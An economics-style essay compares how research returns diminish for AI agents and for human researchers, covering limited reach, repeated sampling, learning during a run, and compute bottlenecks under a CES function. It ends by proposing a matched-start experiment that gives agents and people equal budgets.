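Agents in the model only replace people, but in practice AI often makes people faster. METR expects a person who uses agents efficiently to beat both a person and an agent working alone at every budget, though it notes evidence that AI help sometimes makes people slower. Cunningham and Shetty think replacement will matter more in the long run but are unsure whether replacing people or speeding them up has the larger effect now. If agents also raise r_H, progress will not fall back to its old pace after each jump.

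**The model assumes that old discoveries don't open up new ones.** In practice, a new method brings new settings to tune, and agents are good at tuning. Each human breakthrough could therefore give agents more discoveries to make. If every discovery beyond the agent's reach opened up one within it, agents would contribute steadily for as long as people kept making breakthroughs. Cunningham and Shetty accept that this happens but leave it out for simplicity. The single jumps in their model are most plausible over a period too short for people to change the problem much.

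Estimates of how far agents can get are also imprecise. Cunningham and Shetty put the value of an agent in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one passage and about a month in another. METR's later runs on a single problem gave horizons between zero and about $3,300, or up to 22 hours of work at the wage METR assumed.

A discussion of the model on LessWrong, an online forum, raised a further difficulty. Forecasts of explosive progress, such as Eth and Davidson's, usually concern AI that can do all of AI research. An experiment run in the next year or two would test agents that can do only part of it, so finding sharply diminishing returns would not show what happens once agents can do all of it. The model's arithmetic supports this. With the example's human search rate, an agent can never be worth more than $230,000 of human work on the problem if its reach is 0.9, or more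 than $461,000 if its reach is 0.99, but there is no limit if its reach is 1.

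## Theory: repeated attempts compared with learning during the work

According to the repeated-attempts account, an agent could eventually make any discovery, but extra money mostly buys more tries at the same problem. If an agent's hundredth try is no better informed than its first, its returns depend only on the number of tries and the chance that each one succeeds.

### The chance of at least one success

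Suppose each attempt solves a problem with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success and 200 give 87%. At $50 an attempt, the second $5,000 adds little more than a third as much to the chance of success as the first. The problem does not get harder, since the next attempt after 100 failures still has a 1% chance. The second $5,000 is worth less in advance only because one of the first 100 attempts will often have succeeded, so the manager won't need to spend it.

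In practice the manager doesn't know p, and each failure is evidence that p is low. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10%, 1%, 0.1% or 0.01%.

| Attempts | Chance of success, p = 1% | Chance of success, p unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 18.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 68.2% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 90.8% |

From 10 attempts onwards, each tenfold increase in attempts adds 23 to 25 points to the right-hand column, so the curve is close to log-linear. The same figures apply to a benchmark with equal numbers of four kinds of problem. Sampling can also look like depletion. The manager's first attempt has a 2.8% chance of success, but after 100 failures the next has about 0.2%, although neither the agent nor the problem has changed.

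Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that in general, if the density of problems with a very small chance p of being solved per attempt is proportional to p^(b−1), the share still unsolved after n attempts eventually falls in proportion to n^(−b). Doubling the attempts then halves the unsolved share if b = 1, but leaves 81% of it if b = 0.3. They tested small open models on 128 mathematics problems and confirmed that the failure rate fell exponentially with attempts on each problem, while the average across problems followed a power law.

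Their mathematics data came from Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), who made up to 10,000 attempts per problem in *Large Language Monkeys*. The share of problems with at least one correct attempt often rose almost log-linearly with the number of attempts. On a set of real software faults, the share solved rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Five attempts per fault with a cheaper model also solved more faults than single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29.6% against 26.7%) and cost less ($10.80 against $51).

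These gains depended on tests that could pick out a correct attempt. Brown and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems without such a test, increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.4%. The share solved by the best method of choosing an answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Voting, for example, selects the most common answer, so it misses correct answers that are rare.

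When a check is unreliable, more attempts also raise the chance of a false success, by the same formula. If the check passes one wrong attempt in a thousand, 1,000 wrong attempts will produce at least one false success 63% of the time.

### The best of many scores

For a task with a score, such as the manager's speedup, what matters is the best attempt. Suppose the chance that an attempt gives a speedup of more than x points is e^(−x/s), where s is the average. The best of n attempts should lie near the level that one attempt in n exceeds. Setting e^(−x/s) = 1/n gives x = s ln n. The exact expected value is

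s(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) ≈ s(ln n + 0.58)

Doubling the number of attempts therefore raises the expected best result by about 0.69 × s. With s = 0.5 points, the expected best is 2.6% after 100 attempts, 2.9% after 200 and 3.3% after 400. The nth attempt adds s/n on average, so the elasticity is about 0.19 at 100 attempts.

The log-linear result depends on the exponential tail. For scores that follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the expected best of n attempts as roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n) for large n, so each doubling of n adds slightly less than the last. If extreme results are more common, and the chance of exceeding x falls as x^(−α), the best score grows as n^(1/α), which is a power law, the curve economists usually fit to human research.

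Economists have modelled human research as sampling. Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) uses a search model to explain why American patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment rose sixfold. Researchers in the model draw new production techniques at random, and breakthroughs get harder to find as technology advances.

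In the simplest version, each attempt is a draw from the same distribution. After n draws, the next sets a new record with probability 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. If the total number of draws grows by 5% a year, the number of records per year stays constant, even though more people are searching each year. With a power-law tail, each record also exceeds the last by the same percentage on average, so growth is steady.

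Sampling therefore has diminishing returns for people as well as AI. The repeated-attempts account also depends on the claim that people improve the distribution they draw attempts from as they work on a problem, while agents mostly don't.

A small amount of learning can make up for a large difference in price. Suppose a person's attempt costs $500, ten times the agent's, and also starts with a 1% chance of success, but each failure raises the next attempt's chance by one percentage point. After each has spent $5,000, the person has a 43% chance of having succeeded and the agent has a 63% chance. After $10,000 each, the person is ahead, with 90% against 87%. Without learning, the person would have only an 18% chance of succeeding within 20 attempts.

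### Separating learning from luck

The shape of a score curve is poor evidence of learning, since a heavy tail can make pure luck look like steady progress. Elo ratings, best known from chess, get round this by using only who beats whom. Suppose one run makes k₁ attempts and another makes k₂, all from the same distribution. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best of the lot, so the first run wins with probability k₁/(k₁ + k₂). In the Elo system, a player with a lead of d points wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). The two match when

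d = 400 × log₁₀(k₁/k₂)

Each doubling of attempts therefore adds 120 points. If every attempt uses the same amount of compute, repeated sampling gives a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, and gains above that line suggest learning. By luck alone, a run with twice the compute should win two times in three. If it wins three times in four, its lead is 191 points, about 70 more than expected from luck alone.

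An agent can rise above the line without learning. If it spends an hour setting up and then samples at a steady rate, it makes three times as many attempts in four hours as in two, so its rating rises by 191 points in one doubling of time. In one two-week coding contest, leading human contestants rose above their line over the longer period, while agents fell below theirs by the end of a day.

An agent may fall below the line because it has stopped working, not because it has stopped learning. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 665 runs on research-engineering tasks and found that the agent quit early in 66% of them. This accounted for 28% of the late flattening in the average curve. Runs in a similar position that continued gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline.

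A more direct test compares one long run with several fresh starts of the same total length. In *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team gave Claude Opus 4.8 twelve hours on each of 17 tasks. One continuous run scored 43.0 on average, while the best of six separate two-hour runs scored 36.1. The agent was using what it had learned earlier in the run, so a strict version of the repeated-attempts account is wrong.

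*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on 13 tasks with budgets of roughly $60 to $1,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, a single long run averaged 0.47, and the best of four runs, each with a quarter of the budget, averaged 0.54. The two studies used different models and tasks, but their fresh starts also differed in length. Some of the full runs in *Fork-and-Flush* lasted several days, so a quarter of the budget could allow many hours of work. Both results would make sense if agents learn a good deal in the first few hours and then mostly refine the same idea.

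Wang and colleagues saw such a slowdown on one machine-learning task, where a small open model's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve.

### Memory, training and shared notes

Better memory, an obvious remedy, raised scores but did not make them rise faster over time. The Seed team compared two versions of Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks, one with a context window of 200,000 tokens and the other with a million. The version with the larger window scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

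An agent can also get stuck because of what it remembers. Cai and colleagues periodically started four copies from the best files so far, each with an empty chat history, and continued with whichever did best. This raised the average score to 0.78 for the same total budget. On the 11 tasks where they tested the parts separately, clearing the history raised the score from 0.45 to 0.55, making copies raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71. Clearing the history kept the useful progress saved in the files but removed the old reasoning, which seems to have led the agent back to the same approach.

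An agent's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns during a task has to fit in its files and context. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) removes that restriction with a method called TTT-Discover, which trains the model on the problem it is trying to solve. In each of 50 rounds, the model makes 512 attempts, many of them starting from promising earlier solutions, and training then makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

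Standard training of this kind maximises the average score, which favours safe attempts. TTT-Discover instead maximises

log E[e^(βR)]

where R is an attempt's score, E is the average over attempts, and a larger β gives more weight to the best ones. One outstanding attempt can then count for more than many decent ones. A run costs about $500, and the natural comparison is the best of 25,600 attempts by the untrained model. In a contest to speed up a program for graphics chips, the attempts improved as training went on, and the best eventually took 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip, against 1,371 for the best human entry.

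The method needs a score that registers partial progress. A pass-or-fail problem teaches the model nothing until an attempt passes.

Agents can also learn from one another. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) let identical agents share a log while solving unfamiliar puzzle games. Three communicating agents did as well as 13 separate ones, and five did as well as 33. Agents working alone failed one game in all 64 tries, but teams of five solved it 65% of the time. Repeated failures by separate agents are therefore weak evidence that they cannot make a discovery.

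Park and colleagues traced how agents built on each other's ideas in a shape-packing problem. One agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its program was slow. A second agent rebuilt the idea from the written description and made it fast enough for a wider search. A third extended the rule to the walls of the box. The team scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single agents.

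Sharing also had drawbacks. Five communicating agents with a fifth of the usual budget each did worse than one agent with the full budget. On a set of computer tasks with no reliable measure of partial progress, a team of two did no better than two separate attempts.

### Copies of one model

Separate runs of a model are statistically independent draws, though their results may be similar. Similar results mean a smaller σ, the spread of results across runs. Halving σ halves the gain from each doubling of the number of runs but doesn't change the shape of the curve, so similarity doesn't make returns fall faster than independent sampling implies.

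Some leading models do seem to vary little from run to run. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.6-sol scored well, but its runs were so similar that extra ones added little. On a task that involved writing a computer-checked mathematical proof, five of its runs reached 47.9 points, while eight teams of ten agents built on a much smaller model reached 52.0 for the same price.

The same experiments give a rough check on the exponential tail, which implies equal gains per doubling of agents. Across 12 tasks, 20 separate agents achieved between 60% and 94% of the gain that about 100 achieved. An exponential tail implies 62% and a bell curve 74%. So equal gains per doubling is close to the most generous assumption about repeated attempts that is consistent with these data, at least for the small model.

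Within a run, however, each attempt starts from the last. Cai and colleagues used a language model to judge which programs from eight runs took similar approaches. The programs fell into five clusters, and each run tended to stay in one cluster. The runs' final scores ranged from 68 to 100 and stayed far apart despite considerable extra spending. On that task, copies differed a good deal from one another, and most of the repetition was within runs.

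Communication can reduce the variety between agents too. Wang and colleagues report that ten teams of ten beat a single team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where they compared the two. Agents copied good solutions from each other, which helped small teams but made agents in large teams converge on similar solutions. The largest teams also saw only part of their shared forum, which may have held them back.

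### What equal budgets would show

If agents mostly make repeated attempts while people learn as they work, each doubling of spending adds about the same amount to an agent's results but a growing amount to a person's. The invented figures below use the earlier agent, whose attempts cost $50 each and gain half a point on average. The person's yield grows with the square root of spending, which is a power law with an elasticity of 0.5.

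| Expenditure | Agent's yield (speedup) | Human yield (speedup) |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| $10,000 | 2.9% | 1.9% |
| $100,000 | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| $1 million | 5.2% | 19.0% |

The curves cross at about $35,000. The agent could match the result the person gets with $100,000, but it would need to spend about $4.6 million. If the limited-reach account is right, the agent might not match that result at any budget. Few experiments have the budget to distinguish these two cases just by spending more on the agent.

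In *EdgeBench*, an S-shaped curve with a ceiling fitted average progress against the logarithm of time better than a straight line did, with a typical error of 0.39 points against 0.72. This is weak evidence of a limit on the agents themselves, because scores could not exceed 100 and a mix of easy and hard problems also produces an S-shape under pure sampling.

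## Theory: other inputs run short

The three accounts so far attribute falling returns to either the stock of ideas or the agent. On the scarce-inputs account, returns can fall even when neither is the problem, because research also needs experiments, someone to check the results and a problem worth working on. If the research manager's computers can test five changes a day and one agent already proposes a hundred, a second agent adds another hundred proposals, but the computers can still test only five.

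### The constant-elasticity function

Economists describe this kind of shortage with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. Let L be cognitive labour, meaning the thinking done by people or AI, and let C be experiment compute. Research effort is then

R = [αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This R can serve as the research effort in Jones's equation. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters relative to labour. Doubling both inputs doubles R.

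The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1, R is a weighted sum, and enough labour makes up for any lack of compute. At ρ = 0, the function becomes C^α × L^(1−α), which economists call Cobb–Douglas. More labour still always helps, but doubling labour alone less than doubles R. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the inputs become useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers.

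The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), expresses the same thing in terms of prices. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

When compute and labour are complements, so that ρ is negative, adding labour alone can speed up research only up to a limit. If both inputs are 1 today, R is 1. If compute then stays at 1 while labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and R approaches α^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, the limit is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, however many AI researchers are added. Ten times as much labour makes research 2.4 times as fast, and a thousand times as much makes it 4.9 times as fast.

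The value −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing, which estimated σ between labour and capital at about 0.7. Epoch AI used it to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop AI research from accelerating itself. Tom Davidson examines that argument in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* and gives −1.2 to −0.15 as the range of economic estimates. The limit is extremely sensitive to the true value within that range.

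| ρ | σ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.3 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 6.8 | 102 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | none |

The row for ρ = −1 can be read as a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, neither of which can replace the other. Making the thinking instant would only double the project's pace.

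Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that within this range compute would not hold back the early stages of an acceleration. The third column partly supports this, since a hundredfold increase in labour gives a pace of 6 at ρ = −0.2 and 10 at ρ = 0. But the gap widens with a thousandfold increase, which gives 10 and 32.

The limit also depends on the weights. If companies buy inputs in the cheapest mix, α equals compute's share of research spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) puts that share at about two-thirds. Setting α to two-thirds lowers the limit at ρ = −0.4 from 5.7 to 2.8.

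A shortage of other inputs also makes self-sustaining acceleration harder. Acceleration still requires r × s to exceed 1, but if better software only multiplies AI researchers, s falls from 1 to a third in the Cobb–Douglas case with that weight on compute. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r for three areas of AI by three, which puts them all below the threshold. If ρ is negative, s keeps falling as labour increases, and the acceleration dies out unless each discovery makes the next one easier.

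The imbalance between labour and compute could become very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if an expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. A company short of experiments could ease the shortage by using some of those chips to run experiments instead, though its total number of chips would still limit how many it could run.

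### Company data that point both ways

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from AI companies' own choices. They collected headcounts, wages, compute prices and training compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 company-years. If a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants, then

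ln(C/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

where w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of the line is σ. Suppose compute halves in price relative to wages. With σ = 0.7, a company buys 1.6 times as much compute per employee, so compute takes a smaller share of its budget. With σ = 2.58, it buys six times as much, and its compute spending triples relative to its wage bill.

The companies behaved more like the second case. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. Taken at face value, this means labour can easily replace compute and there is no speed limit.

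Whitfill and Wu then made one change, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, meaning its research compute divided by the compute it used to train its models. Cheaper chips do not make these experiments cheaper if the models grow faster than chip prices fall. By this measure, the price of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet a growing share of companies' spending went to compute, which suggests that compute and labour are complements. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that companies must use the two inputs in fixed proportions.

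The two results therefore depend on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, cheap chips relieve the shortage, but if they can't, the shortage returns with each new generation of models.

The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. Once the regression holds training compute constant, only headcount varies on the left-hand side, so the estimate of −0.10 measures how staffing moved with prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

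The ratio is also doubtful. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the training runs behind released models took 23% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies. Together with OpenAI's tenth, these figures suggest that other work costs several times as much as final training, though that work includes making synthetic data as well as running experiments. A wrong ratio would not harm the estimates if the true ratio had stayed constant at each company, but Denain and Wu have only one period for each, so nobody can check whether it did.

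The 2.58 estimate also depends heavily on how compute prices are calculated. Another method gives 0.89, just below 1, on the complements side. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right.

### Do researchers wait for compute?

People who expect a bottleneck point out that researchers can't tell whether a new training method will work without running it. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that engineers who write and debug code several times faster just join the queue for computers sooner. He cites a METR evaluation of Anthropic, in which progress in overall capabilities doubled between October 2025 and October 2026 while staff informally reported a twelvefold productivity gain.

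Complementary inputs would produce a gap of about that size. With fixed compute, equal weights and ρ = −0.4, multiplying labour by twelve multiplies the pace by 2.6. But Anthropic's compute was far from fixed. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts growth in the company's compute spending at fourfold a year. The gap could also arise because staff overrate their own gains or because problems are getting harder, even without a shortage of compute. Most of the evidence that METR found most informative is redacted in its public report.

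The best argument on the other side is that compute's share of company spending is not falling as compute gets cheaper. A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the compute available for AI experiments had grown about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while the labour devoted to frontier research had grown perhaps a thousandfold or ten-thousandfold. If the two were strong complements, labour should have become the bottleneck long ago, and compute's share of spending should be falling. According to Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, compute costs Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai more than salaries and everything else combined. That total includes compute used to serve customers, so it is only loose evidence about research.

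Davidson found this argument compelling against the simple version of the function. It is weaker against the version with near-frontier experiments, because companies with ever larger models have to buy more compute just to keep running the same number of experiments. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, and it didn't. Another commenter replied that an individual company could still have kept running as many near-frontier experiments by spending a steady share of its growing budget on them.

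In a thought experiment from the same exchange, a company has OpenAI's computers, but its researchers think ten times more slowly and the best of them is only as good as OpenAI's median researcher. Its progress would surely be much slower, perhaps ten times slower. If so, researchers who were ten times faster and better than OpenAI's should speed up progress a great deal, unless the benefit of extra ability happens to run out at exactly the present human level. Someone who believes in the bottleneck can answer that the slow researchers would leave computers idle, whereas real researchers keep asking for more. Davidson thinks this answer has some merit, but that even the slow company could probably use extra compute for automated searches.

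Researchers can also get more from the same compute by working at a smaller scale, stopping failing runs early and predicting some results without running anything. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) measured part of this ability. AI models and human experts attempted eight research tasks, with a budget of 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for each attempt. The model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert.

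They also tested whether more thinking could replace compute directly. An older model, Opus 5.0, had to write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments unless the current one finished first. It began to predict results and set criteria for abandoning runs. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, and total cost rose by 53%. The interval for the efficiency factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so the result is consistent with no gain.

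These results count against strict fixed proportions, at least for small experiments. The tasks fitted on a single chip and scoring usually took under ten minutes, so the results are weaker evidence about frontier research, where one test can occupy thousands of chips. Current agents may also be too bad at designing experiments to benefit from extra compute. When *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) moved an agent to much faster chips, the average score an automated reviewer gave the agent's papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

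Even with unlimited chips, research would be short of time. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and a larger cluster doesn't always shorten the wait. Philip Trammell argues that standard growth models are based on the mistaken assumption that research can be spread across any number of workers at once (summarised in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

A direct test would vary the inputs. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomising both labour and compute, or, more cheaply, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to be informative. With equal weights, twice the labour raises the pace by 38% if ρ is −0.4 and by 41% if it is 0, a difference no manager could detect. A hundredfold increase in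 labour would multiply the pace by 3.9 in the first case and by 10 in the second, and agents make such an increase affordable.

### Checking and problem choice

Outside AI research, the scarce input is often the time or equipment needed to check a result. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can verify a candidate solution with almost no effort. In those fields, AI systems have generated huge numbers of candidates and improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and its result may leave much of the question unanswered.

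*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports on a survey of 637 American and British researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week, but nearly half had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. The scarce-inputs account predicts such a backlog, though a backlog can also grow because AI makes weak hypotheses easier to write down. If a project takes two weeks at a desk and ten in a laboratory, making the desk work instant speeds the project up by only 20%. AI could still help by picking which hypotheses to test first. Laboratories can also add capacity. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that run experiments around the clock on subjects from battery chemistry to cancer therapies.

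In mathematics, the input that runs short can be specialists' time to check proofs. If a specialist has to read every proof and can read ten a month, agents that write 200 a month will mostly add to the backlog. A program that checks formal proofs removes that limit, but it checks only whether a proof is correct. Someone still has to decide which theorems are worth proving, and good problems may then become the scarce input.

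There is little evidence on problem choice. Jaffe and Sherburn count it as part of research taste but didn't measure it, because every task stated the problem in advance. They tested something similar by hiding the scoring rule on four tasks, so the model had to work out what to measure. Opus 5.0's compute efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The experts had seen the scoring rule, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with experts who had not.

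When an agent's progress slows, it is hard to tell whether the agent is choosing problems poorly or can't reach the remaining discoveries. The two cases differ in how much human time it takes to restore progress. If an hour of a person's advice on what to work on restores the agent's progress for a month, the agent could reach those discoveries all along.

### Equal budgets with a fixed supply of experiments

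Suppose the manager can spend any amount on labour but has a fixed supply of experiment compute. The invented figures below are based on ρ = −0.4, equal weights, no depletion of ideas, and the assumption that agents provide ten times as much useful labour per dollar as people. Each figure is the pace of research relative to the pace with $10,000 of human labour and the original compute.

| Spending on labour | People, original compute | Agents, original compute | People, ten times the compute | Agents, ten times the compute |
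|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| $100,000 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 24.5 |
| $1 million | 3.9 | 4.9 | 24.5 | 39.2 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 5.7 | 56.6 | 56.6 |

Returns to both people and agents diminish as progress approaches the same ceiling. Agents approach it on less money, so at any given budget their returns look closer to exhausted, even though they never make less progress than people. At a budget of $1 million, handing the agents' work to a person would not speed it up, whereas ten times the compute would make it eight times as fast. Under the limited-reach account, the result would be the reverse. The ceiling is the same only if people and agents choose equally informative experiments. If one of them needs half as much compute per result, its ceiling is twice as high.

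When the manager can buy compute as freely as labour, at steady prices, this theory predicts no fall in returns, because doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Agents then save money only on labour, which was the smaller part of the bill in METR's runs. If the budget covers every input, shortages would reduce returns only where money can't quickly buy what is missing, such as more of one specialist's time or a later deadline.

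## The test: equal budgets from matched starting points

The four accounts make different predictions about agents and people who get the same money to work on the same problem.

| Account | Agent curve | Human curve | Do they cross? | What a second equal budget buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stock | Bends gradually | The same curve, shifted sideways on a logarithmic spending axis | No | A little less than the first, from agents and people alike |
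| Limited reach | Rises fast, then goes flat | Keeps rising | Yes, at the expenditure horizon | Almost nothing from agents, nearly as much as before from people |
| Repeated attempts | Rises by about the same amount per doubling | Rises by more with each doubling | Yes, if people learn enough as they work | A small gain from agents, a larger one from people |
| Scarce inputs | Approaches a ceiling | Approaches the same ceiling more slowly | No | Little if experiments stay fixed, as much as the first if they double too |

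Curves that cross would count against the simplest versions of the shared-stock and scarce-inputs accounts, but would still leave several explanations open.

### Why one pair of curves cannot decide

In the apple-picking example, agents find 17.3% of the possible improvements with $10,000 and 19.8% with $22,000. Repeated attempts could produce these results if $1,000 bought 20 attempts and an average attempt were worth just under 3 points. A shortage of experiments could also produce them if ρ were −0.4 and the ceiling were about 29%.

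| Spending on agents | Limited reach | Repeated attempts | Scarce experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 12.6% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| $10,000 | 17.3% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| $22,000 | 19.8% | 19.8% | 19.8% |
| $44,000 | 20.0% | 21.8% | 21.6% |

At $44,000 the curves are still less than two points apart, and agent runs usually vary by far more than that. On the 12 tasks that Wang and colleagues used, the standard deviation of a single agent's score ranged from 18% to 129% of the average, with a median of about 36%. If the standard deviation were also 36% here, distinguishing an average of 20.0 from one of 21.8 would take about 125 runs of $44,000 each, or $5.5 million. The gap is wider at $5,000, but the early part of a curve also depends on how long an agent takes to set up its tools.

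A poor harness can also flatten a curve. *AgentDiscover* compared five ways of organising an agent's search on a problem from a programming contest. The best matched the contest winner after $22 of model spending, while the second-best needed $73 and was still behind when the budget ran out. Letting agents work together can matter even more. On a task that involved writing a computer-checked proof, Wang and colleagues got 19.0 points out of 100 from the best of 100 separate agents and 54.8 from the best of ten teams of ten. Anyone who had tested only separate agents would have put the plateau at about a third of the score the same model could reach.

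Agents also stop early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, both agents could check their remaining money, computing and time, but each left more than half of its model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline. If experimenters plotted progress against the budget granted, the curve would flatten because the agent had stopped spending.

The opposite mistake is to credit a better harness for a gain that came from spending more. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) points out that the same agents with the same tools score higher when someone runs them several times and keeps the best result. A fair comparison of harnesses therefore holds total cost equal.

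### The matched-start comparison

A person and an agent can bring a program to the same score and leave different improvements undiscovered. The comparison uses that possibility in three steps:

1. Take one program. Let people improve one copy and agents improve another until both copies have the same score.
2. Give each copy to fresh agents and to fresh people who have not seen the earlier work.
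3. Give all of them the same budget and measure how much further they get.

Cunningham and Shetty supply the equation behind this test. One consequence of the equation, listed by METR, is that agents will do worse relative to people on a problem where agents have already worked. The comparison, extra arms, sample sizes, thresholds and total cost below are new proposals based on those published models.

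In the apple-picking example, agents and people each find about 19.8% of the improvements with their first $22,000, so the two programs match. People have searched everywhere equally, so 80% of the improvements that agents can reach remain in the people's program, compared with about 1% in the agents' program. Fresh agents with another $22,000 therefore find 15.9 percentage points on the people's program and 0.24 on the agents' program. Fresh people find about 15.8 points on either, because they can reach every improvement and both programs have the same total left.

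The other accounts can also produce a tie at 19.8% after the first $22,000, but they predict different gains from the next $22,000.

| Account | Agents, after people | Agents, after agents | People, after people | People, after agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited reach | 15.9 | 0.24 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Shared stock | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 15.8 |
| Repeated attempts, each from scratch | 1.5 | 1.5 | up to 8.2 | up to 8.2 |
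| Scarce experiments | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 19.8 |

With a shared stock, only the amount already found matters, not whether people or agents found it. All four figures are the same because a dollar buys as much from agents as from people in this case. If agents were cheaper, their two figures would be higher than the human ones but still equal to each other.

The last row covers the case where ideas do not run out and each new run has its own supply of experiments. A second run then makes as much progress as the first, whoever carries it out.

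### What repeated attempts predict

In the third row, every attempt is assumed to produce a whole new program, which agents keep only if it beats the one they started with. $22,000 buys 440 attempts. With the exponential distribution from the earlier section, each has about a 1 in 780 chance of scoring above 19.8, so there is a 43% chance that at least one will. The expected gain is 1.5 points, which depends on the score to beat but, again, not on who reached it.

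The human figures in that row assume that yield grows with the square root of spending, so doubling total spending raises yield by 41%, or 8.2 points. New people might gain less, because some of what their predecessors learned is not written down in the program.

Agents may instead make small changes to the program they receive, and a given model tends to try the same kinds of ideas first. The gain from further spending then depends on how the program was made as well as how good it is. In the earlier variant of the example, the agent can find the other four fifths of the improvements at a hundredth of its usual rate. Its second $22,000 would add 3.5 points to the agents' own program, but 17.8 to an equally good program made by people. The matched-start comparison would show almost the same pattern as it would under a hard limit on reach.

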